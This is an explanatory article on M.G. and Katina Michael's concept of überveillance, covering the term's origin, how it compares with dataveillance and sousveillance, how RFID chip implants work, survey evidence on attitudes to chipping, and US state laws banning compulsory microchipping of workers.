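# Überveillance: M.G. Michael and Katina Michael's concept of surveillance embedded in the body

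## What is überveillance, and where did the term come from?

Überveillance, also spelled uberveillance, is constant electronic surveillance that in its ultimate form uses devices embedded in the human body. M.G. Michael, a theologian and historian, coined the word in May 2006 during a lecture at the University of Wollongong in Australia. He has since developed the concept with his wife, Katina Michael, an information systems scholar. In their books and articles, they have used the term to warn that identity chips, satellite positioning and large databases were converging and would eventually be combined inside the body.

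### The definition

M.G. Michael and Katina Michael set out their definition of überveillance in October 2007 in a short workshop note, *A Note on Überveillance / A Note on Uberveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2007). They described "an omnipresent 24/7 electronic surveillance" that is both "always on" and "always with you" because the technology behind it is inside the human body.

"Always on" means that the monitoring runs continuously, without waiting for a suspicion or an event. A street camera can meet that condition, but a person can walk out of its view. "Always with you" means that the monitoring device travels with the person. A mobile phone comes close, though its owner can leave it in a drawer. Nobody can do that with a device under the skin, which is presumably why the definition ends with technology embedded in the body.

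The Michaels also caution in the note that being everywhere does not mean knowing everything, a point that summaries of the term tend to omit. A log may place someone in a building at nine in the evening without showing why they went. The Michaels feared misinformation, and that even a complete record could be misinterpreted or deliberately manipulated. Their later journal article, *Uberveillance*, attributes this weakness to missing context and quotes the Australian researcher Marcus Wigan: "context is all."

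The definition is unclear about how much of this already existed. In the book chapter *Uberveillance*, Michael and Michael (2009) softened "omnipresent" to "almost omnipresent" and added that überveillance was "not yet entirely arrived". Yet in the same chapter they justified the new word by the need to convey a "present reality", after two decades of technical change and a transformed national security climate. The word therefore covers both an end state, with devices in bodies, and the trend towards it. Whether überveillance has come about depends on which meaning is used.

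The word "überveillance" replaces the French prefix in "surveillance" with a German one. Roger Clarke (2021) explains that "surveillance" comes from the French verb *veiller*, to observe or watch out for, and that the prefix *sur* adds the sense of watching over. (Clarke is the Australian information-systems specialist who coined "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through systems that hold their personal data.) *Über* is German for "over" or "above", so the literal meaning is the same as that of "surveillance". But in English "uber" has also come to mean taken to an extreme, and the Michaels gloss it as "above and beyond" and "exaggerated".

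In January 2009 Katina Michael gave the prefix a more political reading. In a university news item that Civil Liberties Australia reprinted, she tied it to exaggerated government surveillance in the name of national security. She also said that Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, used to look down and was now "on the inside looking out". The term therefore combines excessive surveillance with surveillance from inside the body. Either can occur without the other, as when a state watches its citizens excessively but implants nothing in them, or a hospital implants a chip in a patient but doesn't monitor the patient excessively.

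### How a chip implant works

Much of the early writing on überveillance concerns the chip implant, a small electronic tag that sits under the skin. Surgeons had long been implanting pacemakers and other electronics, as Michael, Michael and Ip (2008) pointed out in *Microchip implants for humans as unique identifiers*, but this tag's only purpose was to identify its bearer. Their case study dealt with VeriChip, a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag about the size of a grain of rice that stores a unique 16-digit number.

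The implanted tag has no battery. A reader held close to the skin emits a radio field, and a tiny coil in the tag turns some of that energy into enough current to power the chip briefly. The chip sends its number by disturbing the field in a pattern that encodes it. The reader then passes the number to a database, which holds the useful information, such as a name, a medical record, or permission to open a door. Someone who reads the tag without access to the database gets only the number.

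A tag of this kind only partly meets the 2007 definition, because it is always with its bearer but hardly ever on. It transmits only when a reader comes within a few centimetres, and it cannot determine its own location. Its location can be inferred only when a reader at a known spot records the tag's number and the time. Continuous tracking would require readers almost everywhere, or another device with a satellite-positioning receiver, a transmitter and a power supply. Combined, such parts would provide automatic location identification, the ability to establish who someone is and where they are without human effort. Überveillance in the full sense needs this combined ability, but the tag can only identify its bearer.

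The implanted tag does offer permanence. Michael and colleagues wrote of a "unique lifetime identifier", a single number attached to one body for good. A person can cancel a bank card or change a password, but replacing a number under the skin takes a procedure, and every database that has stored the old number still has it.

### Who coined it

M.G. Michael came to the subject from the humanities and Katina Michael from technology. His profile at The Conversation, a website for academic authors, lists degrees in arts and theology, a doctorate from the Australian Catholic University, and guest lecturing at Wollongong from 2005. Her doctorate, according to her *CV*, traced the technological development of the automatic identification industry, whose products range from bar codes to RFID. She finished it at Wollongong in 2003, later added a master's degree in transnational crime prevention from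 the law faculty, and became a professor at Arizona State University in 2018.

In *Introduction* (2016), M.G. Michael gives the fullest account of how he coined the term. He recalls that during question time after a guest lecture on the "Consequences of Innovation" in May 2006, a student doing honours research with Katina Michael asked where all this surveillance was heading. M.G. Michael coined "überveillance" because he could find no existing word that brought together everything he had been thinking about: Big Brother, dataveillance, microchip implants, RFID, satellite positioning, location-based services, the thirteenth chapter of Revelation and the *Übermensch*.

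The last two items reflect M.G. Michael's background as a theologian. In Revelation 13, nobody may buy or sell without the mark of the beast on the right hand or forehead, and some Christian opponents of implants have read that passage as a description of them. The *Übermensch*, Friedrich Nietzsche's figure of a humanity that surpasses itself, adds the hope of enhancement to the fear of control. Michael also credits the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who used "technique" to mean all the methods that aim at maximum efficiency in a society. He suggests that überveillance stands in a similar relation to surveillance, as monitoring organised for efficiency above everything else.

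M.G. Michael coined the word, although it is often credited to both Michaels. In their 2007 note, the Michaels trace the term to a presentation by "the primary author" in May 2006, and their shared author biography in Michael and Michael (2022) credits him alone with introducing the concept. Clarke also credits him alone, citing his unpublished lecture notes from the time for a Wollongong course on information technology and innovation. The university's publicity may have added to the confusion, since the 2009 news item opened by attributing the invention to Wollongong "researchers" before explaining that M.G. Michael had conceived the word in a guest lecture.

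All of this evidence goes back to M.G. Michael or people who worked with him, so none of it is fully independent. But nobody appears to have made a rival claim, and the 2007 note, his own account and the lecture notes that Clarke cites all give the year as 2006.

### From a lecture to a literature

The word moved quickly from the classroom to conferences. In September 2007 the Michaels took it to the annual meeting of the world's data protection and privacy commissioners in Montreal. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *29th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* puts attendance at over 700 people from 53 countries. The conference covered data protection in general over four days, so that figure doesn't show how many delegates heard about überveillance.

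Überveillance was the theme of the Second Workshop on the Social Implications of National Security, which Wollongong hosted a month later, on 29 October 2007. Seventy-three people registered, and Clarke gave the keynote, on what überveillance is and what to do about it. Most of the programme concerned existing powers and systems, including police access to stored communications, electronic passports, detention without charge and the profiling of drivers through satellite tracking. The Michaels edited the proceedings, *From Dataveillance to Überveillance and the Realpolitik of the Transparent Society* (Michael and Michael, 2007). The term therefore first appeared in print in the title of a volume much of which did not involve implants.

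The 2009 chapter appeared in a book by the Michaels on automatic identification, from bar codes to chip implants. In the chapter, they wrote that überveillance could not exist without dataveillance, because personal data systems would still record whatever the implanted technology collected.

In the summer of 2010, *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, published by the main international body of electrical engineers, ran a special section on überveillance. It included a version of Clarke's keynote, *What is Uberveillance?* (2010), which criticised corporate marketers for promoting monitoring technologies and governments for buying them without enough scepticism. Katina Michael later became the magazine's editor-in-chief, the post she held at the time of Brown's interview *Katina Michael*, so the magazine's later coverage may be weaker evidence of outside interest.

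The Michaels also edited a book, *Uberveillance and the Social Implications of Microchip Implants*, published in 2014. M.G. Michael's *Introduction* (2014) opened it with the story of the lecture, and the publisher reissued the chapter two years later. The most recent major work is Michael and Michael (2026), *Uberveillance Almost Twenty Years On*, a ten-page retrospective in the January 2026 issue of *Computer*, the IEEE Computer Society's magazine.

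### The Macquarie Dictionary entry

Accounts of the term often mention its entry in the Macquarie Dictionary, the standard dictionary of Australian English. *Vote 1 uberveillance* (McIlwain, Michael and Michael, 2009) reproduces the entry, which defines the noun as "an omnipresent electronic surveillance facilitated by technology", specifically technology that "makes it possible to embed surveillance devices in the human body". The entry lists "uberveillance" first and gives "überveillance" as a variant.

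The lexicographers kept the Michaels' references to omnipresence and the body but left out the caution that omnipresent surveillance is not omniscient. The dictionary definition is also a little looser than the Michaels', since it requires only technology that makes embedding possible.

The Michaels' 2009 chapter dates the Macquarie Dictionary entry to 2008, and other evidence supports this. On 16 January 2009, the university announced that the word was "now in" the dictionary and in the running for Word of the Year 2008. Candidates for that title were words the dictionary had already added. Macquarie describes its committee as reviewing additions, and CityNews' *And the word of the year is…*, on the 2013 contest, reports that the list came from the annual update of the online edition. So the entry very probably went online with the 2008 update, and it was certainly there by mid-January 2009.

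"Uberveillance" won the technology category, one of eighteen in the Word of the Year awards. Winners in other categories included "lolcat", "baby brain" and "chicken-wing tackle". The committee chose "toxic debt", which it considered the root cause of the global financial crisis, as the overall Word of the Year. "Uberveillance" was not among the five words that received an honourable mention, and the People's Choice award went to "flashpacker".

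Being a candidate was not rare either. The linguist Benjamin Zimmer (2008), in *Macquarie WOTY candidates*, counted 85 candidates in the previous year's contest, five in each of seventeen categories. An entry shows that Macquarie's editors thought a new word was worth recording, but it is weak evidence that many people were using it. Several of that year's category winners have hardly been heard since.

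### Use beyond the authors' circle

Evidence of wider use is thin. The word reached the press early, but in each case below the journalist reported it as the Michaels' term. Wordnik, an online dictionary that collects example sentences, has one from 2007 by the American privacy writer Robert Ellis Smith, who reported that M.G. Michael "says that he originated the term". Australian outlets followed around the time of the Macquarie vote. *Humans 'will be implanted with microchips'* (Asher, Michael and Michael, 2009), a story for the news site ninemsn, quoted M.G. Michael on the difference between looking down and looking out. Katina Michael was the source for Computerworld's coverage of the idea in 2010 and for The Register's *Welcome to 'uber-veillance' says Australian Privacy Foundation* in January 2015.

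The academic picture is similar. Clarke has discussed the concept more than anyone else, but he gave the keynote at the Michaels' workshop and wrote a 2013 article with Katina Michael on the tracking of mobile devices. In 2021 the American Association of Geographers put "uberveillance" in the title of a panel, a sign of recognition from another discipline. The panellists, however, were Clarke, M.G. Michael and Steve Mann, the inventor who coined "sousveillance" for watching the powerful from below, and each came to speak about his own term.

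Where others adopted the term, they used it more loosely. The Register applied it to wearable gadgets and household devices with an internet connection. A 2009 example on Wordnik extends it to the satellite-tracking bracelets that dangerous prisoners wear. Clarke's own explanation includes artefacts "affixed onto" a person as well as those inside. Wiktionary, whose volunteer editors label the word slang, defines it in terms of widespread electronic devices, "especially" chips in bodies. This is the closest thing to a definition developed independently of the Michaels, and it does not require an implant.

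Other surveillance scholars studied the same subject under a different name. Monahan and Wall used the term "somatic surveillance" for battlefield systems that treat soldiers' bodies as nodes in a network, commercial devices that monitor health, and RFID implants that identify hospital patients.

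## What does it add to dataveillance and sousveillance?

Clarke introduced "dataveillance" at a symposium in 1986, twenty years before M.G. Michael's lecture. Clarke (1988) defined it in *Information technology and dataveillance* as "the systematic use of personal data systems" to investigate or monitor the actions or communications of one or more people. By Clarke's account, the Oxford English Dictionary found earlier uses of the word in a 1972 law review article and a 1979 newspaper. But he gave it a definition and a theory, and the Michaels started from his version.

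Most of the techniques Clarke had in mind were office routines. In computer matching, an agency compares two sets of records, such as tax and welfare files, and picks out the people whose entries conflict. In profiling, it works out what past offenders or good customers had in common and searches its files for others who share those traits.

In 2018 Clarke and the law professor Graham Greenleaf changed "use" in the definition to "creation and/or use". By then, organisations had set up many systems specifically to generate data trails for their own benefit. The change brings the definition closer to überveillance, because an implant that logged its wearer's movements would also create data that nobody would otherwise have.

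### Watching data instead of people

Clarke (1994), in *The Digital Persona and its Application to Data Surveillance*, explained why organisations would prefer monitoring data to watching people physically. Physical surveillance takes a lot of staff and equipment. In most countries, with exceptions such as Romania and East Germany, the expense had limited it to people who had attracted the state's attention. Checking records that an organisation already holds is far cheaper, so the organisation can monitor whole populations.

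This argument also gives a reason to doubt that implants will spread. Every person tracked by implant needs a device and a procedure, and an organisation has little reason to pay for these if phones and payment cards already supply most of the same data.

Clarke called the model that an organisation builds from such data a digital persona. The organisation updates it with each transaction and uses it "as a proxy for the individual". A lender, for instance, may judge a borrower by their credit history without meeting them. People can also project a persona of their own. Clarke gave the example of new arrivals in the United States who take out an unnecessary loan to create a credit record. People have much less influence over the personae that organisations impose on them.

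An imposed persona can mislead even if every entry in it is correct. Agencies define income, marital status and dependants differently, so an official who joins their files may get a false picture of someone who answered every question honestly. The Michaels' main objection to überveillance, that complete data can still mislead, therefore extends a weakness Clarke had already found in dataveillance.

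### Constant and embedded

The Michaels stated the difference most directly in *Toward a State of Überveillance*, their introduction to the 2010 special section. They wrote that what was static or discrete in dataveillance becomes constant and embedded in überveillance. An address on file is static until someone updates it, and a card payment is a discrete event with a gap before the next one. A tracking implant would close the gaps, though the Michaels accepted that it would still depend on dataveillance.

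The claim about constancy is the weaker half of this contrast. Clarke's 1994 paper describes how British police arrested an extortionist in 1989 as he withdrew money from a cash machine he had never used. Clarke thought the most likely explanation was that someone was monitoring every cash machine for that one card and alerting officers nearby. So dataveillance could probably work in real time two decades before the Michaels' paper. The media scholar José van Dijck, cited in Lyon's *Surveillance* (2022), also describes dataveillance as continuous, which further narrows the difference.

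Embedding is a more substantial addition. Clarke pointed out that most identity documents depend on a "seed" document, usually a birth certificate, that has no direct link to the person's body. Several people can use the same one, and a matching program may then combine them into a single false persona. A number under the skin would tie the record to one body, provided nobody could copy or move the chip. This idea was not entirely new, since Clarke's paper had mentioned implanted chips, already common in animals, as an identifier that someone might impose on people. The Michaels combined the implant with continuous tracking and named the result.

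### From who, where and when to why

The 2010 paper describes automatic location identification as the first of two stages in überveillance. It records who was where and when, and a series of these records makes a track. Clarke (2013) noted in an interview with M.G. Michael that an observer can also use a track to infer where someone is likely to go next.

In the second stage, an analyst or a program tries to work out why the person was there, what resulted and how they went about it. Instruments in the first stage can measure identity, position and time, and other instruments can check those measurements, but nothing in that stage measures motive.

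Suppose a hospital gives its staff tracking implants that never fail. The log shows that a pharmacist entered the drug storeroom at 02:10 and left at 02:25, and in the morning a box of morphine is missing. She may have taken the box to a ward that had run out and forgotten to sign for it. She may have stolen it. Or an outsider with no implant may have taken it before she went in to get away from a threatening visitor. All three accounts fit the log, though only one can be true.

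Probability theory shows why a more accurate log would not help. The odds of theft against an honest errand, once the log is known, are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

P(log | theft) / P(log | errand)

The numerator is the probability of seeing this log if she stole the box, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if she was running an errand. If a fifteen-minute visit at 02:10 is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if the recorded position is accurate to the centimetre.

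A longer log might help by showing where the pharmacist went after leaving the store. An errand is more likely if she went straight to the ward, and theft is more likely if she went to her car. Constant monitoring therefore provides evidence that isolated readings miss. But she may have gone to the car for her glasses, and the best evidence, such as the ward's request and the patient's chart, comes from outside the tracking system.

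This problem is why Michael and Michael warned in 2007 that omnipresence does not guarantee omniscience. The hospital log would also be open to the manipulation they feared. A thief who knew how much managers trusted the log could wait for the pharmacist's visit and let her take the blame.

The objection covers only part of the danger. Clarke points out that correct inferences about people's intentions and associates can also threaten them. For example, a government that correctly identifies everyone who attended a protest can harm them without being omniscient.

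### The exclusive-or illustration

The Michaels illustrated the gap between facts and truth with the exclusive or, a logical operation that gives "true" only when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so two true inputs give "false".

The exclusive or does not describe how facts combine. If it is true that the pharmacist was in the drug store and true that the box is missing, then joining the two statements with "and" gives another true statement. The exclusive or is false for two true inputs only because it means that one is true and the other false. It also gives a fixed answer for every pair of inputs, whereas the hospital's records are compatible with several answers. It is only an analogy for the Michaels' real point, which is that true premises can leave a conclusion open.

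It does apply literally when an investigator wrongly assumes that two explanations rule each other out. If the pharmacist took one box to the ward and stole another, both explanations are true, so the claim that exactly one is true is false. This type of error is narrow, and the argument about omniscience doesn't depend on it.

### Sousveillance and equiveillance

Sousveillance reverses the direction of watching. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) proposed giving individuals tools to observe those in authority. Its examples include taxi passengers who photograph drivers and citizens who photograph the police officers at their door. In 2001, Mann, Nolan and Wellman staged five performances with wearable cameras and computers in the streets and shops of a Canadian city, partly to see how staff would react. When the recording was visible, front-line security and service workers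 often responded with counter-performances.

Mann (2004), in *Sousveillance*, distinguished hierarchical sousveillance, in which people record those with more power than them, from personal sousveillance, in which people record activities they take part in, for example by keeping a diary with a wearable camera. He called the balance between surveillance and sousveillance "equiveillance". *Seizing control*, an article on his experiments, reports his claim that a first-person record works like an aircraft's flight recorder, because it gives the individual evidence to set against the institution's.

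Clarke doubts that sousveillance can do so much. In the 2013 interview he criticised the writer David Brin's proposal for transparency in both directions, which he read as a claim that sousveillance would solve everything. The proposal would require police forces and camera operators to open themselves to inspection, and Clarke called it "fanciful" to expect the powerful to give up their power.

In the best-known example of sousveillance, Los Angeles resident George Holliday filmed police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. Mann and colleagues note that the video led to a trial but not to convictions. That is true of the first trial, but a federal jury convicted two of the four officers in 1993. The video forced the authorities to act, but the outcome depended on prosecutors and courts.

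### Could an implant wearer watch back?

The bearer of a simple identity chip can't use it for sousveillance, because it has no camera or microphone and gives the bearer no record of who read it. A hobbyist who programs a chip to open their own front door controls the whole system, but still can't observe anyone with it.

Mann's own equipment shows that a device in or on the body can serve its wearer. For decades he wore computers connected to electrodes on and under his skin, along with the EyeTap, eyewear that records what the eye sees. After security guards pushed him out of the Art Gallery of Ontario, his laboratory added retroactive recording to all its seeing aids so that wearers would have evidence of any similar incident. Mann designed the equipment himself and decided what it recorded and where it sent the data. He draws the same distinction between surveillance, which the authorities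 control, and sousveillance, which the individual might control.

A wearer who wanted to watch back would therefore need a device that senses its surroundings, access to what it records, and some control over who else receives the recordings. Commercial devices often don't give wearers enough of that control. DATA-PSST's *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014) argues that sousveillance depends on what happens to the data as well as on who holds the camera. A fitness tracker shows its owner their heart rate, but the readings also add to a detailed profile of the owner. If a company holds that profile, the tracker serves both self-monitoring and dataveillance.

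### Is sousveillance really separate from surveillance?

The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen thinks not. Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, defines surveillance as sufficiently extensive observation of a person that aims to obtain information about them by a suitable method. He then tries six conditions that might mark off sousveillance, and finds counterexamples to each:

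- **Less power than the target.** A lone Swedish agent who shadows KGB officers in Moscow is weaker than they are, but is clearly carrying out surveillance.
- **Openness.** Street cameras remain surveillance when signs announce them.
- **Public access to the results.** Paparazzi take their pictures for publication.
- **Reciprocity.** This would exclude a bystander who discreetly films a violent arrest, which supporters of the term want to include.
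- **Private individuals as watchers.** A stalker is a private individual.
- **Moral goodness.** Drivers who photograph speed cameras to help others avoid fines are watching the authorities, but to society's cost, while police surveillance of organised crime can do good.

Thomsen concludes that scholars should drop the word and say, for example, that citizens are carrying out surveillance of their government.

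His argument assumes that nothing can be both surveillance and sousveillance. He attributes this assumption to the term's supporters, and Mann's table of contrasts gives him some reason to. Without the assumption, most of the difficulty disappears. Sousveillance could simply be surveillance by the weaker party, with a vague boundary, and the Swedish agent would be an example of both.

Thomsen also doesn't test the condition that the recorder takes part in the activity, which is central to Mann's 2004 paper. This condition rightly excludes the stalker and the Swedish agent, because neither takes part in what they observe. But it would also exclude the most famous case, because Holliday was a bystander too. It therefore can't define sousveillance as a whole, though it may define personal sousveillance.

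Überveillance avoids this objection because the Michaels present it as a form of surveillance, not as its opposite. However, people use the term for several forms of surveillance, which is a different problem.

### Three readings of "über"

In the 2013 interview, Clarke distinguished three meanings of the prefix. The first is surveillance across all space and time that makes an organisation all-seeing or even all-knowing, at least about a particular person. The second is exaggerated surveillance, with too little justification or too wide a scope. The third is master surveillance, in which an organisation consolidates or coordinates many streams of information.

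Only the first sense gives an implant an important role, because the person carrying it can't leave it behind. Exaggerated surveillance needs no particular technology, and a school that filmed its pupils all day would qualify. Master surveillance needs compatible databases and either permission or willingness to join them.

In its narrow sense, überveillance means continuous monitoring through a device in the body. The term is also used more broadly for surveillance that is excessive or combines many sources, with or without an implant.

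| Term | Who watches whom | What sets it apart | Implant needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataveillance | Organisations watch people | They monitor data about people | No |
| Sousveillance | People watch those in authority or record their own activities | The recorder has less power or takes part | No |
| Equiveillance | Each side watches the other | Watching from above and below is in balance | No |
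| Überveillance, narrow sense | Whoever receives the device's data watches its bearer | Monitoring is continuous and comes from inside the body | Yes |
| Überveillance, broad sense | Usually organisations watch people | Monitoring is excessive or joins many sources | No |

The broad sense adds less to the older vocabulary than the narrow one does. A critic can call any kind of surveillance "exaggerated". Master surveillance is close to Clarke's original meaning of dataveillance, which he informally explained in 1986 as the consolidation of personal data from multiple sources. Those sources now include live video and location feeds as well as stored records, but the principle is the same. The older terms leave out the implant, so the case for a separate word rests mainly on the narrow sense.

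## Have the warnings about implants held up?

The warnings have only partly held up. Identification implants remain rare, and no government has made them compulsory for its population. Some of the harms the Michaels expected have appeared, but mostly through devices and records outside the body.

### The case against implants

In their 2010 paper *Toward a State of Überveillance*, the Michaels objected that someone other than the wearer would control the implant. They also expected trust to fall. An employer who can check where staff are at any moment has less reason to take their word, and staff who know this have less reason to be open. The Michaels added that chips can fail and are hard to remove. They foresaw a division between people with and without implants, and lifelong numbers replacing names. They exempted medical devices from their objections.

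They also claimed that no "balance" of freedom and security is possible while someone else can control the implant or its data. This claim has some merit. Suppose a company chips its staff only to open the front door, and a year later installs readers for the same chip outside the toilets. The staff never agreed to the new monitoring, and they can't leave an implant on the desk as they could a key card.

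The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Banks and phone companies also control data about their customers, and the law still limits what they may do with it. In a 2017 case about an employer's monitoring of a worker's electronic communications, the European Court of Human Rights told national authorities to ask whether the worker had advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Graveling, Winski and Dixon (2018) discuss the case in *The Use of Chip Implants for Workers*, a study for the European Parliament, and think similar tests might apply to chips. Such tests can strike a balance while the employer still holds the data.

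The medical exemption weakens the claim further. Clinics can adjust a pacemaker and read its data, yet the Michaels accept pacemakers, presumably because they benefit the wearer. Control by someone else is therefore not enough to make an implant unacceptable. A narrower claim is still defensible, that wearers need enforceable limits on whoever runs the system because they can't easily withdraw.

### What became of the chips

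The 2010 paper estimated that about 2,000 people had identification implants and quoted a forecast that companies would sell 1 million to 1.4 million chips by 2020. Its main examples were VeriChip and three organizations that used it: the Baja Beach Club, CityWatcher and the Mexican attorney general's office.

VeriChip's maker stopped marketing it in the year the paper came out, apparently because of "poor acceptance", according to Graveling and colleagues. A partner firm continued for a time, then stopped too. The Baja Beach Club, a nightclub business, had used the chips to identify VIP guests. CityWatcher, an American security company, had implanted chips in two workers and said it had been unaware of a vulnerability to hacking that was discovered later.

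The Mexican case is the most likely example of compulsion. Some reports put the number of chipped staff at 18 and others at 160. None establishes whether the staff had a choice, but they apparently needed a chip to enter a new anti-crime information centre. Some reports also described the chips as protection against kidnapping, which makes little sense because the chips can't report their location.

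Nobody keeps a systematic count of implants. Graveling and colleagues found estimates from 2,000 to 10,000 in January 2018, and suspected that the people supplying the estimates had an interest in high numbers. By October 2019, CPA Canada's *Would you implant a microchip in your hand?* (2019) had repeated an estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 from the technology site Ars Technica. The number could have risen fivefold in under two years, but the gap more likely reflects different guesses.

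The later figures are no more reliable. Carnegie Council's *The Rise of Preemptive Bans on Human Microchip Implants* (2024) gives "more than 50,000", and Washington State Standard's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026) repeats that number. The current figure is therefore no higher than the lower estimate from 2019. In April 2022, the trade site Biometric Update reported that several thousand people had chips from the Swedish firm DSruptive and that Walletmor, which makes payment implants, had produced just over 500.

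The forecast was for sales, and some enthusiasts have several implants, but even 100,000 wearers would have needed ten chips each to reach its lower end.

Most wearers appear to be private individuals who want to open doors without a key or just like the technology. About 150 workers at Epicenter in Stockholm received chips in 2015 to open secure doors. The Swedish railway SJ let passengers who already had a chip use it to show their ticket. In 2017 the Wisconsin company Three Square Market offered its staff implants, with a wristband as an alternative.

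### Which harms appeared

The Carnegie Council found no recorded case of an American employer forcing workers to have a chip implanted. Compulsory monitoring did spread, but through worn devices. *Surveillance Vignettes* (Clarke, 2007) cited reports that more than 100,000 Americans on parole or awaiting trial were wearing electronic anklets or wristlets. That is as many people as the highest estimate of implant wearers worldwide.

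In his 2013 interview, Clarke predicted that moving trackers from anklets into the body would be "straightforward". The anklet is still the usual device, probably for technical reasons. Graveling and colleagues note that the battery makes a tracker too bulky to implant easily.

The evidence on failure and removal is mixed. The head of the Swedish implant firm Biohax told Graveling and colleagues that he had taken out four chips, two of them his own, and had seen no ill effects. But he was selling the product, and nobody had systematically studied the health of human wearers. Some chips have caused tumours in laboratory mice, though Graveling and colleagues thought this probably reflected the sensitivity of particular strains. They also describe a coating that helps tissue grow around the chip, which may stop the chip from moving, but leaving the coating off is supposed to make removal easier.

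Security has been a clearer problem. Attackers can eavesdrop on chips, copy them, disable them or alter their data, and Graveling and colleagues found that researchers soon broke each new protection. The risk of copying supports the Michaels' warning about permanence, because an implanted number is hard to replace. But it also makes the chips less attractive to an employer or government that wants reliable identification.

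The warnings about trust and social division remain largely untested because so few people have chips. Lifelong numbers, however, have arrived without implants. India's Aadhaar programme has given more than a billion residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The programme ties a permanent number to the body, as the Michaels expected a chip to do, though the number hasn't replaced people's names.

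### What people said about being chipped

In the paper *Indian Millennials*, Christine Perakslis of Johnson & Wales University and Katina Michael surveyed 453 small business owners in four countries. They asked the owners whether chips under employees' skin would be a more secure way to identify staff in their organisations.

| Country | Owners asked | Said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 111 | 46 | 41% |
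| Australia | 114 | 15 | 13% |
| United States | 117 | 11 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 111 | 9 | 8% |

Overall, 81 owners (18%) said yes. The published table also shows 56.8% for India, but that is India's share of all the yes answers. Differences this large between countries are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Perakslis and Michael also reported an effect of age. About 34% of Millennials, born from 1981 to 2000, said yes, compared with 8% of Baby Boomers. But 62 of the 92 Millennials were Indian. If the Indian Millennials had said yes at the average rate for India, and the rest at the average rate for the other three countries combined, about 29 Millennials would have said yes, and 31 did. Nationality could therefore explain nearly all of the Millennials' high rate of yes answers.

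The main question was about security, so an owner who answered yes didn't necessarily want a chip. Perakslis and Michael acknowledged that recent attacks had heightened security concerns in India, and that small business owners may be unusually willing to take risks.

Perakslis, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived barriers for implanting microchips in humans*, asked 453 small business owners in the same four countries about barriers to workplace implants. The countries differed significantly on technical problems, health risks and the right to control one's own body, but not on religious objections, the digital divide or cultural taboos against cutting the skin. Religious objections may still have been important, since they could have been equally common in all four countries.

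Other surveys suggested that resistance was weakening. Perakslis and Michael report that 55% of college students in 2005 were unwilling to have a chip implanted to reduce identity theft, compared with 32.6% in 2010. For a chip that might save their life, the share unwilling fell from 42% to 22.1%. Yet VeriChip left the market that same year. People who say in a survey that they would accept a life-saving implant would not necessarily pay for one that opens doors.

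*Are we Ready to Use Microchip Implants?* (2021), a study of 804 people in three European countries, found that trust also influenced potential users' attitudes to implants, along with usefulness and ease of use. The respondents were a convenience sample, so the study can't show how common those attitudes were in the wider population.

### How lawmakers responded

Official concern in Europe predates the word "überveillance". On 16 March 2005, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, adopted an opinion titled *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body*. According to the digital rights association EDRi (2005), the group found devices such as pacemakers unproblematic but saw non-medical implants as a potential threat to human dignity and democratic society. The group wanted data protection principles to apply to any implant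 that could collect data about the body.

The group was less absolute than the Michaels. Perakslis and Michael summarise its opinion as allowing that surveillance implants might be justifiable for security or safety. The opinion was also only advisory. In 2018 Graveling and colleagues found no EU law specifically on employers' use of implants, so general data protection, employment and human rights law applied.

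In 2006, Wisconsin became the first American state to legislate on implants, as Fortune (2026) reported. Governor Jim Doyle signed Act 482, which forbids anyone to require a person to have a microchip implanted. Violators face a forfeiture of up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues. The act does not forbid voluntary schemes, so Three Square Market could offer chips to its staff in Wisconsin in 2017.

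By July 2024, 13 US states had banned compulsory implants, according to the Carnegie Council. Washington followed in March 2026. Fortune counted it as the 14th, although LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) counted "at least 11" earlier states. Alabama made violations a felony. Nevada went further than the others by restricting voluntary chipping too. The part of Nevada's law that the Carnegie Council quotes prohibits setting up or taking part in a voluntary chipping programme, which may not cover a person who buys a kit and injects the chip alone.

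The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026) took effect on 11 June 2026. Employers may not "request, require, or coerce" an employee or job applicant to have a chip implanted. Employees can sue for damages, including punitive damages. The law exempts medical devices, as the Michaels did, but only if they transmit no more information than treating or monitoring the health condition requires.

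Brianna Thomas, who sponsored a Washington bill to stop employers from microchipping workers, argued that an employer's power makes free choice "nearly impossible", according to Washington House Democrats' *“Don’t chip me, bro!” House passes Thomas bill preventing microchips* (2026). This is a good reason to ban requests as well as orders, since an employee may worry about refusing either. Thomas also warned that employers could track staff at home, but an ordinary passive chip could not do this unless someone put a reader there.

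The law may not cover implants like the VeriChip. Its definition requires an implant to contain "a unique identification number and personal information", and a VeriChip held only the number. A court might treat the number itself as personal information, but the text is unclear on this.

These laws probably did little to keep implants rare. Most of them forbid compulsory implants, as a precaution against something American employers had not done, whereas VeriChip failed to attract enough voluntary customers.

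### Objections to the warnings

A common reply to critics of surveillance is that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Clarke answers that everyone has something to hide, including passwords, bank details and sometimes their whereabouts. The social scientist Brian Martin (2007), in *Opposing surveillance*, adds that the slogan casts suspicion on anyone who objects. Both answers defend privacy in general, but the case against implants in particular still rests on how hard they are to remove and who controls the data.

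The charge of alarmism is harder to dismiss. Clarke faced it in the early 1990s, when a journal editor wanted him to cut a passage predicting calls to put chips in people. He kept the passage, and human implants did come, the first in 1998 by his account. But the passage also suggested that chips might have to go beside the heart or inside the gums to stop unwilling subjects from removing them, and nothing like that forced use has followed.

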